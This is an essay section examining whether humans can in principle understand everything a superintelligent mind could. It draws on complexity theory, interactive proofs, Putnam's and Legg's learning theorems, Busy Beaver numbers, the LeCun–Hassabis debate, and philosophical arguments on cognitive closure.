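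P is the class of problems that some program can solve efficiently. NP is the class of problems for which some program can efficiently check a proposed solution. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve a problem can check a proposed solution by solving the problem itself. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, but most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP. Aaronson writes that if P equaled NP, it would be as if anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

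Suppose we want to know whether a mathematical statement has a proof no more than *n* symbols long. A computer can check a finished proof of 1,000 symbols almost instantly, but searching through every string of that length would take far longer than the age of the universe. If P = NP, computers could also find such proofs, provided the method for finding them were fast enough to use. The logician Kurt Gödel thought, as he wrote to John von Neumann in 1956, that computers could then take over most of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions.

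Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, though a related problem may have been solved. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the two companies separately published proofs of a version of P ≠ NP for formulas built from addition and multiplication. Proving this version wouldn't settle the original question. Both companies supplied versions of their proofs that a computer can check line by line, but there was no public record of a full independent review by human mathematicians. Aaronson said that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

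If P ≠ NP, a slow mind has good reason to work with a fast one, because the fast mind can do the long search and the slow mind can check the result without having to trust the fast one.

### How a wizard can convince a king

Some claims have no known proof short enough for a slow mind to read. A stronger mind may still be able to convince the slow one that such a claim is true by answering its questions. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof and often describe it with a story about Merlin, an all-powerful but untrustworthy wizard, and King Arthur, who has only ordinary powers.

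Merlin says that two networks, each made of 10,000 dots joined by lines, are different and not one network with its dots rearranged. Arthur can't try every rearrangement, so he tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its dots and asks Merlin which one it was. The test fails if Merlin can see the coin. Otherwise, Merlin can always tell if the networks are different, but if they are the same he can only guess, and he will guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

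Other interactive proofs use algebra. Suppose Merlin claims to have added up the values of a formula for every setting of 100 switches, each of which can be 0 or 1. The formula uses only addition and multiplication. There are about 10³⁰ settings, so Arthur can't add up the values himself. They proceed as follows:

1. Arthur asks for a short formula that gives the total for any value of the first switch, with the other 99 still running through all their settings. He checks that its values at 0 and at 1 add up to Merlin's total.
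2. He sets the first switch to a random number from a huge range, which gives a new total for Merlin to defend. They do the same for the second switch, and so on.
3. After 100 rounds Arthur has fixed every switch. He works out one value of the original formula himself and compares it with Merlin's last answer.

If Merlin's first total was false, he has to send a false formula to pass Arthur's check. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few values, so Arthur's random number almost always leaves Merlin with another false total to defend, until Arthur catches him at the end or earlier.

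In 1990, Adi Shamir extended this method to show that Merlin can convince Arthur of the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. Computer scientists write this as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs and PSPACE for this class of problems. One such problem is finding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Merlin could make Arthur practically certain that the first player can force a win, even though Arthur could never have worked it out himself.

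This strengthens the threshold claim, because it shows that a huge disadvantage in speed need not stop people from finding out whether a stronger mind is right. But it applies only to claims that someone can state with mathematical precision, and Arthur may be convinced without understanding why the claim is true. Merlin only tells him which network Arthur picked, which Arthur already knew. Arthur ends up sure that the networks differ without knowing how, and he couldn't convince anyone else. Similarly, the PCP theorem lets mathematicians rewrite any formal proof so that a reader can be confident in it after checking ten or twenty randomly chosen bits, without seeing most of the proof.

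In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof to be correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to "extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. This shows that mathematicians can believe a proof well before they understand it, though they may still come to understand this one, since they were speaking only weeks after the announcement.

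### Does understanding have a speed limit?

Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method for answering a whole range of questions about it in a reasonable amount of time, which would make speed part of understanding itself. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but can't find the prime factors of 1,591 as easily, even though both tasks concern the same fact. Similarly, someone who needed a century with a dictionary for every sentence wouldn't know Spanish.

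If understanding works the same way, a person who needs a billion years to foresee each consequence of a theory doesn't understand it. But as Egan points out, a mathematician whose brain ran a million times slower would still understand her theorems, so understanding can't depend on how much time she takes. It might depend on the number of steps, because the slowed mathematician still gets from question to answer in a few steps, whereas the person with the notebook needs an immense number.

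A giant lookup table is another example. Human conversations are finite, so a table could in principle list every possible one and give a sensible reply at each point. A machine that looked up its replies there could discuss any theory without understanding it. But the table would be too large to fit in the observable universe. Some critics of Searle argue that a program small enough to exist would need concepts and some ability to reason, because it couldn't store every reply. Aaronson finds this argument interesting but doesn't commit to it. If it is right, understanding is largely a matter of having shortcuts, and we need to ask whether a larger brain could have shortcuts that a smaller one could not.

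### Wolfram's larger brains

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Stephen Wolfram takes a position between Egan's and Yudkowsky's. He starts from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, an unproven hypothesis that almost all systems above a low threshold can carry out equally sophisticated computations, whether they are brains, computers or turbulent streams. On this point he is close to Egan.

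Wolfram also thinks that for most processes, the only general way to find out what they will do is to follow their rules step by step. He calls this computational irreducibility. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some computations can't be done much faster by any other method, but Wolfram's claim that this is the normal case goes well beyond what anyone has proved. If he is right, a superintelligence would often have to wait and see what happened, as people do.

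But some computations have shortcuts. To sum the first million odd numbers, we can add them one at a time or square a million. Wolfram calls such cases pockets of reducibility and holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many. Brains are bad at long computations, so they rely on these pockets, which they capture with concepts. The word "rock", for example, covers countless different images.

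Wolfram suggests that a larger brain might hold more concepts in mind. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, whereas an artificial neural network can contain millions of patterns that look like concepts, most of which have no name. People can hold perhaps five to seven items in working memory, and he expects a larger brain to hold more and to build more layers of abstraction. A person talking to such a mind might understand as little as a dog at a philosophical discussion, which recognizes only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". He presumes that the mind could still give people a rough explanation.

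Wolfram suspects that the difference would come partly from education and partly from ability. People now need only education to understand some programming ideas that seemed obscure when he began designing his own language more than forty years ago. He also says that most higher abstractions don't feel different in structure once he understands them, as Egan would expect. But finding a way through a whole network of shortcuts may take a more capable brain. He offers this as a guess, based largely on his own experience.

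One of Wolfram's examples is weaker than it looks. People can fly helicopters but never managed to control quadcopters, which have four rotors, until digital controllers handled most of the control. Wolfram expects that a larger brain could do better. But engineers understood quadcopters well enough to design those controllers. Pilots couldn't make so many adjustments at once in real time, and Egan made an exception for real-time tasks even in his comparison of computers.

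Wolfram's guess leaves open whether a larger working memory would be a qualitative advantage, as Striepe's objection implied. If a person can sum up a few concepts in a new one and then use that as a single item, five to seven places in working memory may be enough to understand anything. Much of mathematics works this way. But some idea might depend on how a hundred concepts fit together in a way that no summary can capture.

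### Small advantages and large effects

Some writers use the theory of computation to argue that superintelligence would make little difference. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the argument from essays by the technologist Ramez Naam and others:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to difficult classes of problems, such as the hardest ones in NP.
2. Anyone can solve such problems only when they are small, so the best agent solves problems only slightly larger than the others can.
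3. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, and these have small effects even in the long run.
4. So superintelligent machines would change little.

The table of problem sizes seems to support the second step, since a machine 10¹⁸ times faster could solve problems only about 60 units larger. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, thinks every premise is doubtful or false. The theory usually describes the worst case and assumes that only an exact answer will do. Deutsch mentioned the travelling salesman problem as one that can take longer to solve than the universe will last, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Go on boards of any size is at least as difficult in theory, but programs still beat the best human players, because they only have to play better than their opponents, not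 perfectly.

Small advantages can also have large effects, especially in competition. A runner who is a fraction of a second faster wins the race. Gwern gives a chess example using ratings from 2016, when the program Komodo was rated 3358 and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882. By the standard formula, Komodo would score about 0.94 points per game against Carlsen. If we ignore draws and treat this as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a best-of-five match about 99.8 per cent of the time. An advantage in each decision builds up in the same way over a long series.

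Gwern's argument is strongest where rivals compete for the same prize. It doesn't establish how large a superintelligence's advantage would be, but it does show that nobody can infer from the theory of computation that the advantage would be small. The argument also doesn't depend on any qualitative difference between minds. For example, Carlsen might understand all of Komodo's moves after a game and still lose the next game.

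Gwern is more critical of the argument that universality means humans could understand whatever an AI thinks. He writes that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant has existed, and the notebooks would hold the understanding, not the ant. He also asks how anyone would have set up the ant to use them well. People are much better placed because they can already read and write, but extra time and paper will help them only if they can learn to use the notebooks well.

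## Whether one learner can learn everything

Turing proved that a single universal machine can run any program it is given. Scientists aren't given the program and have to work out the rule behind what they observe. Any learning method that a computer could follow will never find some patterns that another method would find, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

Researchers study this question in a simplified form. A learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and predicts each digit before it appears. It succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. Any record of observations can be written as such a sequence. A sequence is computable if some program prints it.

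### A pattern to defeat any predictor

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published the central argument in 1963 in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to turn reasoning from observed cases to new ones into a formal logic. A simple predictor of 0s and 1s shows how the argument works. It predicts whichever digit has come up more often so far, and 0 if there is a tie. Anyone who knows this rule can defeat the predictor by working out its next prediction and writing down the other digit.

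| Digits so far | Prediction | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The sequence is 10101 and so on, and the predictor gets every digit wrong, although a small child could continue the pattern.

A better predictor might repeat the digit from two places back, and predict 0 for the first two digits. It would learn the alternating sequence almost at once. But the same trick then produces 11001100 and so on, and the new predictor gets every digit wrong. We could add a rule for each new pattern, but the improved predictor would still be a program, so the trick would still work. The defeating sequence is always computable, because a program can print it by running the predictor and reversing each answer. So no program can learn every computable sequence. Predicting in probabilities doesn't help either, because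 we can always choose a digit that the predictor gives a probability of at most a half.

If a computer could simulate a person, as Deutsch and Aaronson believe, the trick would work on people. A machine with a perfect simulation of a woman could print a sequence that she would mispredict at every step. She might soon guess what the machine was doing and be able to explain exactly how the sequence arose. She would still fail to predict it, because the machine would print the opposite of whatever she predicted. So a person can understand a sequence without being able to predict it. A superintelligence would do no better against a simulation of itself. The trick bears on the threshold claim because a sequence that one learner can never learn may be easy for another, as 10101 was for the second predictor.

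Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, seems to offer a solution. In its simplest version, it predicts using a weighted mixture of every computable hypothesis. Each hypothesis has a starting weight, usually larger for shorter programs, and those that predict well gain weight. This works well in theory. Under a standard scoring rule, a hypothesis with a starting weight of 1/1,024 can never get more than 10 points ahead of the mixture, however long the sequence. But the mixture avoids Putnam's trick only because no program can compute it.

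Loosening the standard, for example to allow a predictor that a program can approximate ever more closely, doesn't solve the problem (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). Anyone using such a predictor has to stop refining the approximation at some point and give an answer. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, the method isn't usable. Sterkenburg concludes that every usable learning method relies on assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others.

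### How complex a learner has to be

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, turned Putnam's argument into a statement about size. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that prints it. An endless row of 0s has a very low complexity. A sequence that repeats one block of a million coin tosses has a high one, because the program has to contain the block. The complexity of a predictor is likewise the length of the shortest program that does its job. The theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. The proof takes four steps:

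1. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity *n* or less.
2. Putnam's trick yields a sequence that it can't learn, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than *n*.
3. A program can print the sequence by running the predictor and reversing its answers, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.
4. So the predictor's own complexity must be at least about *n*.

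Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than *n* is enough to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. This counts against a single threshold, because extra complexity always widens the range of sequences a learner can be sure to learn. Ignoring a fixed constant, a predictor with a complexity of 1,000 bits can't learn every sequence with a complexity of 2,000 bits, a 2,000-bit predictor can't learn every 4,000-bit sequence, and so on. The theorem allows unlimited time, memory and data, so the difference between two such predictors is qualitative.

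A simple predictor can still learn some complex sequences. One that learns to repeat blocks, for example, can master the million coin tosses. The theorem is only that, at each level of complexity, some sequences need a predictor of about that level. Legg describes what simpler predictors lack as special information that nobody can get just by watching the sequence.

But people can get information in other ways, such as from a teacher or a notebook. Egan's aliens explain what they know, so the theorem doesn't refute his claim. It is a stronger objection to Deutsch, who says that people can create any explanation as well as understand it. If a computer could guess and criticise, as he believes, then there are computable patterns that this method will never find from the evidence alone. Deutsch could reply that predicting digits isn't explaining anything, and that a pattern may have no real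 explanation, but he would then have to say which patterns do have one.

Another of Legg's results supports the threshold claim more strongly. The sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. Consider a predictor that, after seeing *n* digits, runs every program up to *n* digits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It discards the programs that don't match the digits so far, then predicts the next digit using the first remaining program in a fixed order. This predictor is a short program, yet it eventually learns every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. By the 400th digit, that allows about 10¹²⁰ steps, roughly the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of how many operations the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. Any computable pattern in nature is probably well within the limit.

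So there may be a low threshold after all for learning to predict this universe, but the predictor is useless in practice. At the 100th digit it may need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, which would take the largest supercomputers more than 10²⁵ times the age of the universe. It also works by trying programs blindly until one fits, and a person who did the same would find a rule that gave the right digits but wouldn't know why it worked.

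### A ceiling that nobody can reach

Even if learners keep improving, they might be approaching a limit. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter describes one in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He and Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They gave every agent a score between 0 and 1 by averaging its expected performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that in effect predicts as Solomonoff proposed and chooses the actions with the greatest expected reward.

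Hutter compares two games. In noughts and crosses, a player can learn a perfect strategy, and nobody can then play more intelligently. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line to the end of the game, but this takes far too much computation, so players can only get closer to it. Real intelligence would resemble chess, except that no program can compute AIXI even in principle, so any agent someone builds falls short of it and a better one is possible.

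An upper limit is therefore not enough to establish the threshold claim. As Hutter says, minds at the limit could differ only in speed and in the information available to them, but no actual mind is at the limit. If people were close to it, they could record a society of faster minds and follow it in slow motion, much as Aaronson suggested. The score also makes the remaining room for improvement look smaller than it is. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 but removes nine tenths of the shortfall.

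Hutter doesn't know where people stand on this scale. He doubts they are near the top and sees no good argument that they should be, but he can't rule it out. The score wouldn't settle the question, since it measures success, not understanding. It also depends on the programming language used to define which environments are simple.

It also isn't always possible to prove that a learner has become more capable. Legg shows that every consistent system of mathematics has a complexity limit. For any level of complexity above that limit, the system can't prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even though such predictors exist. The limit may be only about 1,000 bits. A machine trying to build a more capable successor might therefore have to rely on experiment, as people do.

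### Busy Beavers

Yudkowsky gave a mathematical argument that deep insights never run out. A Turing machine with *N* states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, either runs forever or eventually stops. The *N*th Busy Beaver number, BB(*N*), is the largest number of steps that any such machine takes before stopping. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

No program can compute BB(*N*) for every *N*. If one could, it would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable, which is to determine whether any given machine ever stops. A machine with *N* states that is still running after BB(*N*) steps will never stop. BB(*N*) also grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Yudkowsky took this to suggest that each new record-holder does something new and interesting. Someone with infinite time would come across all of them, and so encounter what he called "something sorta like"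 an infinite sequence of insights that don't reduce to earlier ones. He thought this was suggestive but not conclusive, and warned that such arguments are dangerous tools.

When Yudkowsky wrote *Complex Novelty* in 2008, mathematicians believed but had not proved that BB(5) was 47,176,870. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge, many of whose members were amateurs, proved it and had a computer check the proof. The collaborators used a small number of general methods to deal with almost all of the nearly 17 trillion possible five-state machines, so most of the apparent variety reduced to a few ideas. But about a dozen machines needed separate proofs, which gives Yudkowsky some support.

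The sixth value is larger than a tower of ten million 10s, each the exponent of the one below. To determine it, mathematicians would also have to work out whether a six-state machine called Antihydra ever stops. Antihydra in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly adds half of the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It stops if the odd numbers in this list ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to come up about equally often, and if they do, Antihydra will almost certainly never stop, but nobody can prove that it won't.

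The Antihydra problem resembles the Collatz conjecture. Start from any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd. The conjecture is that you always reach 1, and mathematicians have failed to prove it since the 1930s. Progress on Antihydra may well require a new idea.

For machines with enough states, the need for new ideas can be proved. Researchers have built a machine with fewer than 800 states that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, on which most of mathematics rests. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove this from the axioms. So nobody can establish the Busy Beaver number for that many states without a new axiom and a reason to believe it.

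This is the clearest sense in which later insights fail to reduce to earlier ones, though they may not really be insights. One reader of *Complex Novelty* couldn't see why solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than carving yet another table leg. The answer might be an enormous number with no reason behind it for anyone to understand. The limit also applies to every computable mind, so a superintelligence would have no general method for finding Busy Beaver numbers. If it found a convincing new axiom, it might be able to explain it to people.

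### Mathematics as an endless task

There are infinitely many theorems, but they include trivial ones such as 845 × 109 = 92,105. A stronger claim is that however much mathematicians have discovered, the important ideas still to come would outweigh the ones they have. If so, no finite account of how to think could be complete, because it would have to include a complete account of how to do mathematics.

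One objection is that a fixed program can list every proof that follows from given axioms, and a fixed simulation of the human race would presumably keep doing mathematics for as long as it ran. The usual answer is that such a list doesn't pick out the proofs that matter, and that the simulated people would get far only by continually inventing new methods, so their starting program was not a finished method. That seems right, but nobody has the measure of mathematical value needed to prove it.

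Minds above a threshold might all be able to understand any part of mathematics, even if mathematics is endless and they could never finish learning it. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch expects knowledge to grow without limit and sees no conflict with his view that people are universal explainers. To contradict him, Yudkowsky would have to show that new ideas not only never run out but at some point require a different brain, and the Busy Beaver numbers don't show that.

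### If the laws of nature are short

Putnam's and Legg's results are about all computable sequences, but the universe isn't an arbitrary sequence. If its basic laws are few and short, a finite mind may be able to grasp them all. All minds above the level needed to do so would then be equal in fundamental physics, even if they still differed in mathematics.

The equations for all known particles and every force except gravity fit on a coffee mug in condensed form. They include about two dozen constants that physicists have to measure, and Einstein's equation for gravity takes another line. By Legg's measure this is very little information, far less than a human genome contains, so complexity alone shouldn't put the laws of physics beyond people.

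In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), the physicist Steven Weinberg argued that a final theory probably exists. He thought that if you keep asking why things are as they are, the explanations converge on a few simple principles. But he allowed that people might not be clever enough to find or understand them, just as nobody will train a dog to calculate the energy levels of atoms with quantum mechanics. A law may be short only when written in the right concepts, and those concepts could be hard to find or understand.

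Other physicists have doubted that there is a final law. David Bohm argued in 1957 that nature may have infinitely many levels, so that every law is an approximation to a deeper one. Stephen Hawking once expected an ultimate theory with a finite number of principles, but said in a 2002 lecture that he had changed his mind, partly because of Gödel's theorem. Fox remarks in passing in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that people may never fully know the laws of physics. Nature might also not be computable, in which case Legg's result about fast sequences wouldn't apply.

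Hawking's appeal to Gödel is a weak argument against short laws. The theorem limits what people can prove from a set of axioms, not how long the axioms are. The standard axioms of arithmetic fit on a page, and nobody will ever finish working out what follows from them. Physics could also have short laws with endless consequences. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 2004 that physics is inexhaustible even though its laws are a finite set of rules.

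Rule 110 is a simple example. Anyone can learn its one law in a minute, but because it is universal, questions about what its cells will eventually do include every Busy Beaver problem. Similarly, in 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can determine, from a description of how the particles in an idealised material interact, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next.

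So a complete grasp of the basic laws would leave most of science to do. Philip Anderson, who studied solids, argued in *More Is Different* (1972) that being able to reduce everything to simple laws doesn't mean anyone can start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. Scientists who study cells or economies need concepts that the basic laws don't supply. The threshold claim could therefore be true of fundamental physics but false of complex systems, if some systems can be summed up only in concepts too large for a human mind. Wolfram's guess about larger brains concerned this possibility.

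### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about how much a human mind can learn. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, the argument began when LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said people are under the illusion that their own intelligence is general. As an example, he said they are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through many lines of play.

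Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it is learning. But he wrote that, in theory, a general system can learn "anything computable" given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines". He also thought it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

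Taken literally, Hassabis's claim about learning is false. A universal Turing machine can compute anything computable, but Putnam's argument shows that no Turing machine can learn everything computable, however much time, memory and data it has. For each computable sequence, some predictor learns it, and a universal machine could run that predictor. But the machine has no method for choosing the right predictor for every sequence. Hassabis would be right if the data included lessons from someone who already knew which predictor to run, which brings his position close to Egan's.

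LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words. He accepted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper can compute whatever a Turing machine can, but said that for most problems this would be hopelessly inefficient. He also repeated an argument from counting:

1. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain. Suppose each is either on or off, so that there are 2¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns.
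2. A simple visual task is to answer yes or no to each pattern. Every way of doing so is a different task, so the number of possible tasks is 2 raised to the power of 2¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰.
3. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. At 32 bits each, about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits describe them all, so brains can differ in at most 2 to the power of 3 × 10¹⁵ ways.
4. So human brains can perform only a minute fraction of the possible tasks.

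The exponent for the brain has 16 digits, and the exponent for the tasks has more than 300,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it shows very little about the gap between minds. A brain a million times larger would have an exponent of 22 digits and would also cover almost none of the tasks. Nearly all of the tasks are random lists of yeses and noes, with no pattern for any mind to understand. The count would matter if another mind could learn some patterned tasks that humans can't, but we can't determine from the count whether such tasks exist.

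LeCun and several colleagues developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They describe human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities shaped by evolution, and propose to judge AI systems by how quickly and efficiently they acquire new skills. Egan could accept that standard, since it is quantitative. But they also want machines to do what people can't, and they say people don't notice the gaps in their own abilities because "we can't perceive our blind spots" (quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*). LeCun had made the same point in a talk at Columbia University, where he said that all the problems people can imagine are problems they can imagine (Columbia Engineering, *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*). If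 he is right, people would feel that their intelligence was general whether or not it was, so the feeling is not evidence for Hassabis's view.

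## Philosophical arguments about thoughts we cannot have

LeCun's remark about blind spots belongs to an older argument in philosophy. Since the 1970s, several philosophers and scientists have held that humans can never grasp some truths because of how the human mind is built. Their critics reply that the arguments for this fail, or that it makes no sense to talk of thoughts no human could ever have.

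In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a problem absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it, and relatively closed if some kinds of mind could solve it and others could not. Elementary arithmetic is relatively closed, because people can do it and armadillos can't. Egan could accept any number of absolutely closed problems without giving up the threshold claim, since no other mind could solve them either. To refute him, someone has to find a problem that is closed to people and open to another mind.

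### Minds with a built-in structure

Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which people could in principle solve, and mysteries, which they never could. He came to this view through his work on language, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Children learn a language quickly from patchy evidence, so they must start with a built-in structure that leads them towards some grammars and away from others.
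2. That structure must also put some possible languages out of a child's reach.
3. Scientists arrive at theories from limited evidence too, so they must have built-in abilities that favour some theories. Chomsky calls these the science-forming faculty.
4. So there are theories that this faculty can't reach. If the true theory of some subject is among them, the subject will remain a mystery to people.

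Chomsky has compared people with a rat in a maze. The rat can learn some complicated routes, but nobody can train it to turn right at every junction whose number is prime, because it can't form the idea of a prime number. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) quotes his view that the existence of human limits is a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology.

It is hard to deny that people have some built-in structure, but it is doubtful that a structure favouring some theories must exclude others. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, complains that writers often infer closure from biology when it is unclear how biology constrains science. A learner can strongly favour some hypotheses at first and still reach the rest if the evidence is good enough, as in Solomonoff's mixture, where every hypothesis starts with some weight. Chomsky himself allows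 that adults might work out a language no child could pick up, by studying it as a puzzle, the way they study physics. If deliberate study can get around the limits of the language faculty, he needs to explain why nothing could get around the limits of the science-forming faculty.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) made a more general argument in *The Modularity of Mind*. A mind made only of modules, which are specialised systems such as those for vision and language, would obviously have limits, but Fodor thought that a general-purpose mind would have them too. He argued that any mind must have a definite structure, which determines the ideas it can form, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". This applies to a computer or an alien as much as to an evolved brain, and Fodor dismissed the idea of a mind without such limits as incoherent.

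A universal machine also has a definite structure, often a very simple one, yet it can carry out every computation. So having a structure doesn't by itself confine a system to a narrow range. Fodor's case is stronger for learning, as Putnam's argument showed. But neither argument establishes whether a human and a superintelligence have different limits, or whether one could teach the other what it had missed.

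Some philosophers reply to Fodor that people can borrow concepts they couldn't have formed themselves. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms by relying on people who can. In the same way, a person could use a machine's word for something she didn't know how to recognise. She could repeat the machine's statements about it, but she wouldn't understand it.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against Chomsky and Fodor using their own view that anyone who speaks a language can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. He imagined a library containing every possible book of up to 500 pages. One of those books must be the best account of consciousness that anybody could write in short, grammatical English sentences. If people can understand every sentence in it, he asked, why couldn't they understand the book?

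One answer is that readers might understand each sentence of an explanation and still miss the point, as a student can check every line of a proof without understanding the argument. Another is that the best English explanation of a given length might not be very good. An infinite supply of sentences also doesn't guarantee that the right one is among them, just as there are infinitely many even numbers but none of them is seven.

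### Could a way of thinking be untranslatable?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson attacked the idea of an utterly alien way of thinking in a 1974 paper, *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. In outline, he argued:

1. If other creatures thought in a way wholly closed to us, they would have a language that was largely true but that we couldn't translate.
2. We can recognise noises or marks as a language only by interpreting some of them, and to do that we have to assume that the speakers share most of our beliefs.
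3. If we can't interpret any of them, we have no reason to think that they are a language at all.
4. We also have no idea what it would be for a sentence to be true apart from translating it. To say when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, we say that it is true if and only if snow is white.
5. So we can't make sense of a language that is largely true and wholly untranslatable.

Davidson thought we couldn't learn much from partial failures of translation either. If we can translate most of what someone says, we can attribute the rest to a difference in concepts or in beliefs, and we have no decisive reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

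Yudkowsky's claim doesn't require a wholly alien language, so it could hold even if the argument about such languages is right. A superintelligence might speak perfect English about the weather, chemistry and most of mathematics, and people would have no doubt that it was talking. The dispute is about any thoughts it still couldn't explain to them.

Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with an example of this kind. Some people, he wrote, have a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk to other adults about many things, but they can never understand Maxwell's equations, general relativity or Gödel's theorem. Nagel asked us to imagine that everyone was like this. Space would still be curved, though nobody could conceive of that. He then imagined beings who understand things we can't, just as we understand things these people can't.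 Such beings could truthfully say that there are things we can't conceive, and he argued that this would be true even if the beings didn't exist.

One of the nine-year-olds might become a philosopher and wonder whether there were things that he and everyone like him could never understand. He would be right, although he couldn't give an example. If another nine-year-old told him, on Davidson's grounds, that his question made no sense, she would be wrong. This is a good reply to Davidson because it shows that we can make sense of a permanent limit on our own understanding without knowing what lies beyond it.

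Nagel's example doesn't show that people have such a limit. He only imagines the higher beings, and Egan doubts that any mind could be above us in that way. "Mental age" is a rough summary of test scores, and it doesn't show what stops the adults in the example from learning relativity, or whether better teaching and a notebook would change that.

In *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Hofweber argues that there are no facts people can't express. His argument depends on what "every fact" means. When we say that Mary knows something, he says, "something" doesn't stand for an object. It sums up a list: Mary knows that snow is white, or that grass is green, and so on through the sentences of our language. "Every fact" sums up a similar list, and we can express each item on it. On this view, facts aren't things out in the world, like planets, that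 human sentences might fail to pick out, so it is almost trivially true that people can express every fact.

Nagel's nine-year-olds could apply Hofweber's reasoning to their own language and conclude that they could express every fact. They would be right, given what they meant by the words, but they still wouldn't understand relativity. Hofweber's conclusion therefore does little to support Egan's view, which requires that people be able to understand what other minds understand.

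Matti Eklund's *Alien Structure* (2024) explores a different possibility, that a language without names and predicates might describe reality better than any human language. People might be able to learn such a language even if they couldn't translate it sentence by sentence, so its existence wouldn't settle the question either.

### Apes, dogs and single-celled organisms

Many people find comparisons with animals more persuasive than these arguments. The British astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that people may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as an ape cannot understand quantum mechanics. In a passage in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, he warns that physics may need concepts people are no more aware of than a monkey is of Darwinism. He thinks very complex systems, such as the brain, might be the first things people fail to understand.

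Deutsch replies to Rees that engineers could build a device to do the work of any brain part that humans lack. This leaves open the possibility that an unaided brain has a limit, and the device would remove that limit only if it became part of the person's own thinking. Someone who relied on a separate device to print out correct answers would be like Searle's man with the rule book, who gives correct answers without understanding them.

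Rees also suggests that complex arrangements of atoms, "whether brains or electronic machines", may never know everything about themselves. He may be right, but a system can contain a full description of its own rules. For example, programmers have written short programs that print their own text. The limit Rees suggests would apply to superintelligent machines too, so it gives them no advantage in principle when they study themselves.

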